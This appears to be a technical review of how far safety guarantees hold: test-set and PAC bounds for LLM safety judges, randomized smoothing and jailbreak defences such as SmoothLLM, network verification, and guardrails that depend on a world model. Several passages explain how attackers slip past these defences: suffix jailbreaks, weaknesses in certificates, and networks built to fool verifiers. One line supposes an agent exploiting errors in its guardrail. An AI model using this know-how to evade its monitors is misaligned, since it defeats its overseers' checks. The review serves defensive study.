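The ordinary adaptor made fewer errors than the tiny one on all four benchmarks, although its certified limit was 100% on each. The comparison slightly favors the ordinary adaptor, because Lamb and colleagues chose its settings by test error. Even so, a team that chose its judge by certified limit would deploy the worse one. The team could instead hold out 1% of BeaverTails, about 3,000 examples, and test the ordinary adaptor on them. If its error was still 14.0%, Hoeffding's inequality would put the limit at 16.2%, below the tiny adaptor's 20.0%.

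Lamb and colleagues compared PAC-Bayes and test-set bounds for their own adaptors, holding out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data. The test-set bound became tighter than the PAC-Bayes bound when around 10% was held out on the two smallest benchmarks (only about 80 examples for Egida) and around 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within 3 points of each other. PAC-Bayes had its largest advantage, 27 points, on Egida when the held-out share was small. The smallest share tested, 0.1%, is less than one example on Egida.

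They object that a test-set bound is the same for a 1,000-bit adaptor and a million-bit one if both have the same held-out error, so it can't explain why models generalise. This is a good reason for researchers to study complexity bounds. But someone deciding whether to deploy a judge mostly needs to know its error rate, and for that purpose the two adaptors should get the same bound.

### What the bounded loss leaves out

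PAC bounds and test-set bounds both assume that the sample resembles deployment. For the judges, Lamb and colleagues say that the calculation must be redone if the model being judged, its settings, its system prompt or the mix of users' prompts changes. Even if the sample includes attacks, as Egida does, the mix of prompts changes if attackers learn what the judge misses and send more of it.

The 80-bit description also depends on the original judge not having learned from the certification sample. The benchmarks are public, and Lamb and colleagues say only that they know of no overlap. If the original judge had memorised some of the answers, the adaptor's description length would not include that information.

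The loss needs checking too. Lamb and colleagues bound the rate at which the judge disagrees with the labels, and missing an unsafe response counts the same as flagging a safe one. If 5% of responses in a deployment are unsafe, a judge that approves everything has an error rate of 5%, which is within a certified limit of 20.0%. Lamb and colleagues also bound the Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the label, which is 0 or 1. A judge that always answers 50% is useless but scores exactly 0.25, which is below the certified limits for all five models on Egida (0.307 to 0.337).

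Next-token loss is an even less direct measure of harm, because a model that predicts web text well will also predict the harmful parts well. Averaging the loss also hides rare failures. If one context in a million triggers dangerous behaviour, a loss of 20 nats in each of those contexts would raise the average by only 0.00002 nats.

The theorems allow other losses. A team worried about missed harm can apply the description-length formula to the unsafe examples alone. The measured error is then the share of those examples the judge missed, and n is the number of them. With 400 unsafe examples and an 80-bit adaptor, the margin is 27 percentage points. A fresh test on another 400 unsafe examples would have a margin of about 6 points.

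## Checking robustness certificates and network verification

PAC bounds and test-set bounds limit a model's average error on inputs like those in the sample. They don't help against an attacker who searches for the inputs where the model fails. With image classifiers, for example, a change too small for people to see can often turn a right answer into a wrong one. A robustness certificate guarantees, for one input, that no change up to a stated size alters the model's answer.

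### Randomized smoothing

For large networks, the standard way to get such a certificate is randomized smoothing. Earlier papers had proved loose versions of the guarantee, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible one for Gaussian noise. For an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, the method works like this:

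1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and run an ordinary classifier on the noisy copy.
2. Repeat this with fresh noise. The "smoothed classifier" answers with the class that the ordinary classifier gives most often.
3. Guess that class from 100 noisy copies, then draw 100,000 new ones and count how often it appears. The exact binomial limit turns the count into a lower bound p on the class's probability.
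4. If p is above 1/2, certify the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

The theorem is that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer after any change of length less than R, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the ordinary classifier answers "stop sign" for 99,100 of the 100,000 copies. At 99.9% confidence, the lower bound p is 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A change of length 1, which is within that radius, could turn one pixel value from 0 to 1, or shift 1,000 pixel values by 8 levels out of 255.

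To see why this works, think of the noisy copies as a cloud around the image. An attacker who changes the image moves the whole cloud, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the classifier can't treat them completely differently. Cohen and colleagues work out which classifier would do worst, among all those that answer "stop sign" for 99% of the original cloud. It is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, with the other 1% on the side the cloud is moving towards. For that classifier, the share of "stop sign" answers falls to

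Φ(2.33 − length/σ),

which is 91% for a change of length 0.5, 63% for length 1, and 50% for length 1.16. The real classifier does at least as well, so "stop sign" keeps its majority up to that point.

This theorem passes the restatement test. It "assumes nothing about f", the ordinary classifier. The certifier generates the noise, so the noisy copies are independent draws from the right distribution. The certifier also measures p on the image being certified, and deriving a radius from p requires a nontrivial proof. None of the premises depends on how attackers work, so the certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

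The 99.9% confidence applies to each certificate, so a system that issues a million could issue up to about 1,000 false ones. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops certificates without sampling for networks with billions of parameters, argues that this rate is too high for security-critical uses. But the rate is easy to reduce. In the stop sign example, lowering the chance of a false certificate to one in a million shrinks the radius only from 1.16 to 1.15. The paper's other objection, that smoothing needs thousands of runs per image, is harder to answer. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one image from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

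### SmoothLLM and its successors

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content it would normally refuse. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts smoothing to defend against jailbreaks that add a string of characters, called a suffix, to a harmful request. The defence makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, runs the model on every copy and follows the majority result.

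As with images, the defender generates the randomness. But the guarantee also assumes that the attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails if and only if at least k characters of the suffix have changed. Given that premise, the defence's failure probability can be calculated by counting. For example, a 240-character prompt might have a 100-character suffix, and the defence might change 24 characters in each of 10 copies. If k is 6, a copy has enough changes in its suffix 97.8% of the time. The defence fails only if at least six of the 10 copies have too few, which happens about twice in 100 million attempts.

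This calculation doesn't involve the language model. Only the k-unstable premise connects the two, and it is an empirical claim about attacks. Robey and colleagues call it a simplifying assumption. When they changed 10% of the characters in suffixes from one automated attack, its success rate fell below 1% for some kinds of change. That is good evidence for the premise for that attack, but SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of a different attack, which rewords requests in ordinary language, on two of the models they tested.

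Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the premise on two models with 7 billion parameters each and found that it fails. As more characters change, the attack's success rate falls but doesn't reach zero. For random character swaps on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success rate = 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

so about 1.3% of attempts would succeed no matter how many characters changed. They replace the old premise with a weaker one, that an attack still works with probability at most ε after k or more changes. For ε = 5%, the curve gives k = 6. In the example above, the calculated failure rate then rises from 2 in 100 million to about 2 in 100,000.

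Even that may be far too low. The formula is valid only if ε holds for each attack prompt separately, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate it from an average over many prompts. Suppose 5% of attack prompts survive any number of changes and the rest never survive six. The average is 5%, but the defence fails on 5% of attacks however many copies it uses. This is the same mistake as assuming that voters with different random seeds err independently when some tasks are hard for all of them. A team could check for this by testing each attack prompt many times and reporting how much the success rate varies between prompts.

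Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their fitted curves may not hold for other attacks or models. They also assume that attackers can't adjust a suffix in response to the random changes.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a step that repairs the altered prompts before the model reads them. Their main theorem says that the majority refuses with probability at least 1 − ε if the model refuses each copy with probability at least

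1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N)),

where N is the number of copies. For 10 copies and ε = 5%, the model must refuse each copy at least 89% of the time. So the theorem turns an assumed refusal rate of 89% into one of 95%. That is close to a restatement, and it gives no reason to expect 89% against the next attack.

Lin and colleagues try to justify this with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a quantity can change. They write that the refusal rate rises by *at least* this constant times the amount of disruption, but a Lipschitz constant only shows that it rises by *at most* that much. A defender can therefore use the argument to work out how much disruption is necessary, but not how much is enough.

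Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) take an approach closer to Cohen's in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. They show the model random subsets of the tokens (roughly, words) in a prompt and take a majority vote. An attacker who changes a few tokens affects only the subsets that contain them, and the defender can calculate how often a subset will contain one. The method assumes nothing about how fragile attacks are.

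The formula in the paper certifies some answers that an attacker could change. Let c be the chance that a subset contains none of the changed words. The formula requires the gap between the two classes' vote shares to exceed 1 − 2c. Suppose a request has four words, the defence shows the model one word at a time, and the model refuses every time, so the gap is 100%. If the attacker changes three words, c is 1/4, and the formula certifies the refusal because the gap exceeds 50%. But the attacker controls three-quarters of the votes, which could be enough to overturn the refusal.

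Changing words can move a share of up to 1 − c from one side to the other, so the gap has to exceed 2 − 2c. With this correction, a defence that shows the model half the words can't certify even one change, and one that shows 10 words out of 100 can certify at most six. The formula doesn't affect Cheng and colleagues' test results, in which the success rate of one kind of attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. Cheng and colleagues also call the certificate "deterministic", although it uses a Clopper–Pearson limit and so has a small chance of being false.

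### What a certificate leaves open

A certified answer can be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class 75% of the time. With σ = 0.5, every image gets a certified radius of about 0.34. Papers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model both classifies correctly and certifies. These are Cohen and colleagues' results on 500 ImageNet images, using the best noise level for each radius:

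| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Certified accuracy requires the right labels, which nobody has for a new image in deployment.

The attack may also lie outside the certified radius. An ImageNet image typically has 150,528 pixel values. Changing each by one level out of 255 is invisible, but the change has length 1.52, which exceeds the radius of 1.16 in the stop sign example. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) cites work arguing that smoothing may be unable to give useful certificates for natural images when the limit applies to each pixel separately. Slightly rotating an image can also change many pixels by large amounts.

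The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. A company that certifies its images and then deploys the ordinary classifier because it is faster has no guarantee. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) calls this a key limitation of its method, which is unsuitable when the output must match the original model's, as in a physics simulation. Even a company that deploys the smoothed classifier must estimate the majority vote from a limited number of noisy copies. With 100 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues' system abstained on 12% of ImageNet images, and they point out that an attacker can make it abstain more often without leaving the certified radius.

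Cullen and colleagues conclude that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate's radius is a distance within which the model's answer doesn't change, though papers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If an attacker has already altered the image, the certificate may protect the wrong answer, so it can't show whether an image has been attacked. They worry that the word "guarantee" will lead people to drop other precautions. They also warn that certificates help attackers by showing them where not to search, so only trusted users should see certificates.

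The best argument for certificates is that researchers have repeatedly proposed defences without them that resisted every known attack, only for others to break those defences with a new one. A certificate rules out every attack within its radius. Cullen and colleagues accept that even partial protection improves security, but think that false confidence is likely to outweigh the benefit.

Their point about altered images is correct, but it matters less if something limits the attacker. Suppose a system receives an image with a certified radius of 1.16, and attackers can make changes of length at most 0.5. The original image is then within 0.5 of the received one, so the smoothed classifier would have given it the same answer. The user still can't tell whether there was an attack, but knows that any attack didn't change the answer. A reviewer can therefore usefully ask what keeps attackers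 within the limit, because this reasoning fails if they can submit any image.

### Proving a property for every input in a set

A network verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and tries to prove, without sampling, that the property holds for every input in the set. It may instead find a counterexample or run out of time.

Suppose a tiny network computes

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5),

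and we want to prove that y never exceeds 0.8 when x is between 0 and 1. The first term is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so y is at most 1, which isn't good enough. This bound is loose because no single x makes the first term 1 and the second 0. Splitting the range into pieces helps. For x between 0 and 0.5, y is at most 0.5. For x between 0.5 and 0.75, it is at most 0.75 − 0 = 0.75, and for x between 0.75 and 1, it is at most 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. This completes the proof. The best verifiers use tighter bounds for each piece, but a large network can still need more pieces than anyone has time to check.

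Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results of the field's annual competition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Second place, with 92%, went to a verifier that researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

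These percentages don't mean that a verifier would succeed on 94% of the networks people use. Nearly a third of the problems come from a single benchmark of text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters but appears in only 18 problems. The benchmark for transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, has two image classifiers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and they classify only about 60% of images correctly. The language models in the SmoothLLM tests are roughly 100,000 times larger than those two classifiers.

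Verification can be slow even for small image classifiers. One of the competition's organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of several networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. These are the results for two of them, when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 2 levels out of 255:

| Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
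| Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

Although the wide network looks less robust, the results don't settle which network is more robust, because a timeout leaves the answer for that input unknown. If every timeout were robust, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network.

A reviewer should also ask what the set of inputs represents. The competition's text benchmark has classifiers that check, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. Its creators paraphrased each sentence, converted each paraphrase to a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contains those points. The verifier proves that every point in the box gets the right label. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and then the proof doesn't apply to it.

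Some of the competition's positive results aren't proofs. One entrant, SobolBox, searches for violations and can report that a property holds when it finds none, which its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". Another, NNV, sometimes uses conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. One tool did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The organisers normally discover false proofs only when another tool finds a valid counterexample, so they may have missed some. To catch more, they include problems with hidden counterexamples or known answers. In the long term, they want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

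### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. The exact value of (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 1, but the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use gives 0, because it rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. If the computer does the subtraction first, it gets 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

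*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) shows that rounding error can invalidate a proof. It gives an efficient way to find images that contradict the result of a "complete" verifier, one that should in principle settle every case. It recommends modelling the rounding in both the verifier and the deployed program, or using quantized networks, which avoid the problem.

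Some verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that these verifiers' guarantees can still fail in deployment. Such a verifier correctly bounds the output that the network would have in exact arithmetic, which can differ from the output on a user's hardware. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in deployment. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

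Rounding errors are a serious problem if the network comes from someone untrusted, because they can design it to exploit those errors. The problem is probably less serious for a network that a team trained itself, if the proof leaves a wide margin. For example, if the proof shows that the correct class scores at least 0.5 higher than any other, rounding errors of around 0.0001 in the scores can't change the answer. A reviewer can ask for the smallest margin and an upper bound on the rounding error in the deployed system.

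Existing fixes cover particular settings. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses one type of certificate, and it cites a verification method that allows for floating-point arithmetic and a formally verified certifier. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, say that it handles rounding soundly on ordinary processors, but they don't say this of its faster graphics-processor mode.

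The competition's organisers faced the same difficulty in judging counterexamples. They run each one in a fixed version of standard software. If the output misses the required threshold by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't count against another tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results reproducible but doesn't make them valid on every system.

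Randomized smoothing mostly avoids this problem. Its theorem covers any classifier, including a network as the computer runs it, with rounding errors. The certifier still has to use the same software and hardware as the deployed system, and computer-generated noise is only approximately Gaussian.

### The argument for statistical guarantees

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that deterministic guarantees for systems such as self-driving cars are "infeasible in practice" because verifiers can't handle the largest networks and the environment is too uncertain. Nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, so a verifier can't check that a network recognises every one of them.

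They propose a statistical guarantee instead, with the form

P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

where the error rate is an average over the inputs the system meets in operation. They don't think a network can achieve a low enough rate alone, so they add a monitor. The monitor groups past inputs by their internal representation in the network and draws boxes around the groups. Some boxes contain inputs that the network classified correctly, and others contain its mistakes. If a new input falls in a good box, the monitor accepts the network's answer. If it falls in a bad box, the monitor rejects it.

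One part of the guarantee bounds the error rate within each box, and the other bounds how often new inputs fall outside all the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two to future work.

The data they suggest for the first part, the known points in each box, also determined where the box is and whether it counts as good, so the team needs fresh data. With 1,000 good boxes, showing with 95% confidence overall that every box has an error rate of at most 1% takes 986 fresh examples per box with no errors, or nearly a million in total. A team that only wants the average error rate of accepted answers can ignore the boxes and test the monitored system as a whole. For the same 1% limit, that takes only about 300 independent accepted inputs with no errors.

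Bensalem and colleagues are right that no proof covers every scene a car might encounter, and a later verifier that handles larger networks won't change that. But their guarantee, like a PAC bound, is an average over the inputs the system normally receives, so it can't replace a robustness certificate when attackers choose the inputs.

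## Checking guarantees that depend on a model of the world

A network verifier proves facts about a network's outputs, but most harm happens outside the network. Proving that a controller never lets a chemical tank overheat requires a mathematical description of how the tank responds to the controller. This description is a world model, and the proof applies to the real tank only to the extent that the model is accurate.

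*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing the safety of powerful AI systems on such proofs. The approach needs a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets the specification in the model.

For the tank, the specification might be that the temperature never exceeds 90°C. The model might be that the temperature rises by at most 2°C a minute with the heater on and doesn't rise with the heater off. The controller checks every minute and turns the heater off if the reading is above 85°C. If the tank starts at 85°C or below, the temperature can never exceed 87°C. The model only limits how fast the temperature can rise, which is easier to get right than an exact prediction. But the proof doesn't cover a heater that gets stuck on, because the model doesn't include that possibility.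 It also doesn't cover an overflow, because an overflow doesn't violate the specification.

For harder problems, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges to such a bound with more computation. The estimate can be too low at any point in the computation, so a reviewer should check whether a paper offers a bound or an estimate.

Their definition also requires the model to include every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification. This is a premise, not something the verifier establishes. Suppose the verifier proves that a violation has probability at most ε in the model, and the model's probability for any event is within d of the real one. Then

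real probability of a violation ≤ ε + d.

If ε is one in a million and d is 1%, the real risk could be 1.0001%. A better model could reduce this figure substantially, but a better proof could reduce it by at most 0.0001 percentage points.

### A cautious choice among theories

Often nobody knows which model is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a list of candidate models, called theories, each with a prior weight. By Bayes' rule, a theory's posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight times the probability of the data under that theory. Each theory also gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. A guardrail needs a bound on the probability of harm under the true theory, which nobody can identify.

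If the true theory is on the list, the highest probability of harm that any listed theory assigns is a valid upper bound. This bound is trivial and usually far too cautious, so the theorems use data to rule out some of the theories.

For independent data, the premises are that:

- the list is finite or countable, and no two theories are the same distribution
- the true theory is on the list with a prior weight above zero
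- the observations are independent draws from the true theory.

For each proposed action, the guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. The theorem is that, with probability 1, there is some number of observations N after which the true harm probability never exceeds the chosen theory's.

The proof first shows that the true theory eventually has the largest posterior weight. The chosen theory then has no more weight than the true one, but the product of its weight and harm probability is at least as large, so its harm probability must be at least as high. The theorem doesn't give N, the point after which the bound holds, so a user never knows whether that point has passed.

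The theorem for dependent data is more useful. It allows observations to depend on earlier ones and on the agent's actions, but it still requires the true theory to be on the list with positive prior weight. The user picks a confidence parameter delta and a cutoff that is less than delta times the true theory's prior weight. The guardrail ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least the cutoff times the combined weight of that theory and all higher-ranked theories. With probability at least 1 − delta, the true harm probability is at most the highest harm probability given by any kept theory, at every step and for every proposed action.

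### Three theories about a doorway

Suppose a delivery robot could pass a doorway at full speed, which would injure anyone stepping out. A camera has recorded whether someone stepped out during each of several short intervals. Three theories, with equal prior weights, put the chance of someone stepping out at 1%, 10% and 40%. With delta at 5%, the cutoff must be below 5% × 1/3, or 1.67%, so we can use 1.6%.

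| | 1 person in 10 intervals | 4 people in 40 intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior weight of the 1% theory | 17.6% | 0.3% |
| Posterior weight of the 10% theory | 74.6% | 99.7% |
| Posterior weight of the 40% theory | 7.8% | 0.01% |
| Bound from the independent-data rule | 10% | 10% |
| Bound from the dependent-data rule | 40% | 10% |

After 10 intervals, the dependent-data rule keeps all three theories, so it does no better than the trivial bound. After 40, it keeps only the 10% theory. The independent-data rule gives 10% in both cases, but 10 intervals may be too few to justify that answer. If the true chance is 40%, the camera will see a person in exactly one of 10 intervals about 4% of the time, and the robot will then underestimate the risk by a factor of four.

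The dependent-data proof tracks 1 divided by the true theory's posterior weight. This number starts at 3. If the 10% theory is true, the number rises to 5.1 when someone steps out in the first interval and falls to about 2.77 when nobody does. Its expected value after that interval is 0.1 × 5.1 + 0.9 × 2.77, which is still 3 apart from rounding. At every later step, the expected next value also equals the current value, so Ville's inequality applies, as it does when limiting false alarms in betting-based monitors. The chance that the number ever reaches 60 is at most 3/60, or 5%. So with 95% confidence, the true theory's posterior weight never falls to 1/60, and the rule never discards that theory.

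This guarantee passes most of the restatement test because its premises don't include a harm rate and the proof shows why a long run of misleading data is unlikely to rule out the true theory. Its weak point is the premise that the true theory is on the list.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound that uses all the theories. It is the largest product of a theory's posterior weight and its harm probability, divided by delta times the true theory's prior weight. In the example, this division multiplies the product by 60, giving bounds of 448% and 598%. They acknowledge that this version can be vacuous.

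The better version also loosens as the list grows. With a million equally weighted theories, the cutoff must be below one in 20 million, so a dangerous theory can affect the bound even when almost all the evidence is against it. Data can never rule out some theories. Suppose we add a theory that the chance is 10% until Friday and 100% from Friday on, and give it a tenth of the prior weight of each other theory. On Thursday night, it fits the data exactly as well as the 10% theory, so the guardrail keeps it and the bound for Friday is 100%. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of overcaution as an open problem.

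### When the true theory is missing

Suppose the true chance is 40%, but the list contains only the 1% and 10% theories. If people step out in 16 of 40 intervals, the 10% theory gets almost all the posterior weight. Both rules then give a bound of 10%, a quarter of the true risk. More data only increase the weight on the 10% theory, because Bayes' rule compares the listed theories with each other without testing whether any of them is true.

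The posterior weights may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give a case that amounts to one where the true chance is 50% and the list starts with equal weights on, say, 10% and 90%. The weights then swing back and forth forever. Whenever the camera has recorded at least two more empty intervals than busy ones, the independent-data rule gives a bound of 10%.

The premise is very hard to meet for an AI that acts in the world, because one theory on the list has to be exactly right about everything in the data. Bengio and colleagues hope that future bounds will need only partial explanations.

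### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated game with 10 possible actions. Each action has 10 yes/no features, and a hidden list of 10 yes/no values determines which features add to its average reward. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory. The game "explodes" if a reward, including random noise, exceeds a threshold, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. Each of the 10,000 episodes lasted up to 25 steps.

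With a very small cutoff, the dependent-data guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With a cutoff near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averages the harm probability over all the theories. The independent-data rule was also very cautious, although the game violates its assumptions.

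Each theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing once the cutoff exceeds about 0.001. In a separate test without a guardrail, the bound was, on average, at least as high as the true harm probability much more often than the theorem requires. But in the cases that matter most, where the true harm probability was 50%, the bound was usually too low at large cutoffs.

Even a guardrail that used the true harm probabilities had a high death rate when it allowed any action with a risk of up to 10%. The theorem bounds only the harm from each action, and twenty-five actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

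The simulation drew the hidden list from the prior, so the true theory was always among the candidates. The experiment therefore tests how cautious the rules are, but not what happens when their main premise is false. A real system would also need a neural network to approximate the posterior weights, and an agent might learn to exploit the network's errors.

### Does a world model only move the problem?

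In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that guaranteed safe AI leaves the main difficulty unsolved: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen, but still supports formal verification as one method among several.

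Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the weights of large networks are far too complex to verify, and the results of the verification competition support this claim. But a system can avoid the problem by leaving the network unverified and having a small, verified program check each action the network proposes.

Other critics point out that biology and human behaviour have no complete set of rules to put into a model. Even with such rules, a proof about a virus would need detailed measurements of the body it infects. A buyer also can't easily tell whether a machine matches the one described in the proof. Supporters reply that the model can be imprecise as long as it errs on the side of caution, as the tank model does. They expect the approach to suit power grids and supply chains better than chatbots.

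This reply works for tanks because engineers can measure how fast a heater warms a liquid, but it works less well for people. A model in which a reader might do anything after seeing a message is cautious, but the verifier would reject every message. Justifying a less cautious model requires evidence about what people won't do, and for a persuasive AI, gathering that evidence is close to answering the original safety question.

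The two sides disagree about machines that make DNA partly because they have different guarantees in mind. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a sequence safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. David Manheim, in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, suggests guaranteeing only that every order has been screened for possible misuse. That is much easier to prove, but the screening could still miss a dangerous sequence.

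Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem moves to a premise about the world, but moving it helps if that premise is easier to check than the original claim. This is true of "The heater adds at most 2 degrees a minute" but not of "The model includes every way this agent could cause harm."

### Self-driving cars and "provable safety modulo assumptions"

Manheim's main example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules about matters such as following distance and right of way. In a simplified version of the following rule, both cars travel at 30 metres per second. The car in front can brake at up to 8 m/s². The car behind takes half a second to react and can then brake at 6 m/s² or more. It needs a gap of

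30 × 0.5 + 30²/(2 × 6) − 30²/(2 × 8) = 33.75 metres.

If the car behind stays at least 34 metres back, it can't hit the car in front, however suddenly that car brakes. But if worn tyres reduce the rear car's braking to 4 m/s², it needs 71.25 metres. The proof is still correct, but 34 metres is no longer a safe distance.

Manheim proposes letting a neural network drive a car while simple, verified code blocks any action that breaks the rules. Estimated failure rates for the sensors and other hardware would complete the safety argument. One commenter doubted that this would work, because the code would either restrict the car so much that it drove badly or allow actions that nobody had proved safe. Manheim replied that the code would mostly need to limit the car's speed and keep it far enough from other vehicles, which is easy to check.

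The original post claimed that if every car followed the rules, cars would *have* accidents only when their sensors were wrong. Oliver Habryka objected that roads can be slippery, software can misread a junction, and pedestrians don't follow the rules. Habryka argued that the theorem is about a toy world and that applying it to real roads is the hard part. Manheim replied that the theorem does deal with pedestrians and is meant to prevent a car from *causing* accidents. Manheim then changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump into the road, other illegal acts, and events such as lightning strikes.

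That word changes which events count as failures. A car that crashes ten times, each time because of someone else, still meets the revised guarantee. The revised claim could be useful to a manufacturer worried about liability, but a passenger also needs to know how often the car crashes.

The computer scientist Tom Dietterich suggested in the comments that the field call its aim "provable safety modulo assumptions", list the assumptions explicitly, and measure progress by how far it can shrink them. Manheim renamed the post accordingly. Dietterich also argued that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because that would require a system to recognise perfectly when it faces something new. Manheim accepted the general claim but disagreed that it rules out narrower guarantees.

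The new name is better because it makes readers ask what the assumptions are. But counting them would be a poor measure of progress, because a paper could replace ten specific assumptions about brakes, tyres and sensors with the single assumption that "the model is accurate", which would be harder to check.

### Where the programme has gone since

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched. It originally aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical areas and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this kind of research in its agenda, but describes sound world models as still "challenging to construct".

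In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why the Safeguarded AI programme cancelled the second phase of its machine-learning work. General-purpose models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme would instead build better tools for those models to use. A formally verified firewall was a possible first demonstration.

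In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann, now the programme director, reports that £18 million has moved from machine learning to these tools and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where verified software has a good record. In an earlier US military research programme, components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter.

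Starting with software makes the world-model problem smaller because people have already defined precisely what most program instructions do. Some of the problem remains, since hardware can fail and specifications can omit an attack. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will come to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme is also developing tools to help people audit them.

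Bengio has continued this line of work at LawZero, a nonprofit. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe an AI that would estimate the probability of statements without pursuing goals. Its training would never reward it for the effects of its answers. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor whose hidden goals would make it dangerous even behind a guardrail.

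This theorem no longer requires the true theory to be on a list, but its conclusion is weaker. Bengio and colleagues measure harm by what a perfect Bayesian reasoner would believe given the training data (the ideal posterior), not by what happens in the real world. The predictor can therefore meet the guarantee and still miss a hazard if the data contain no sign of it. The theorem also excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse.

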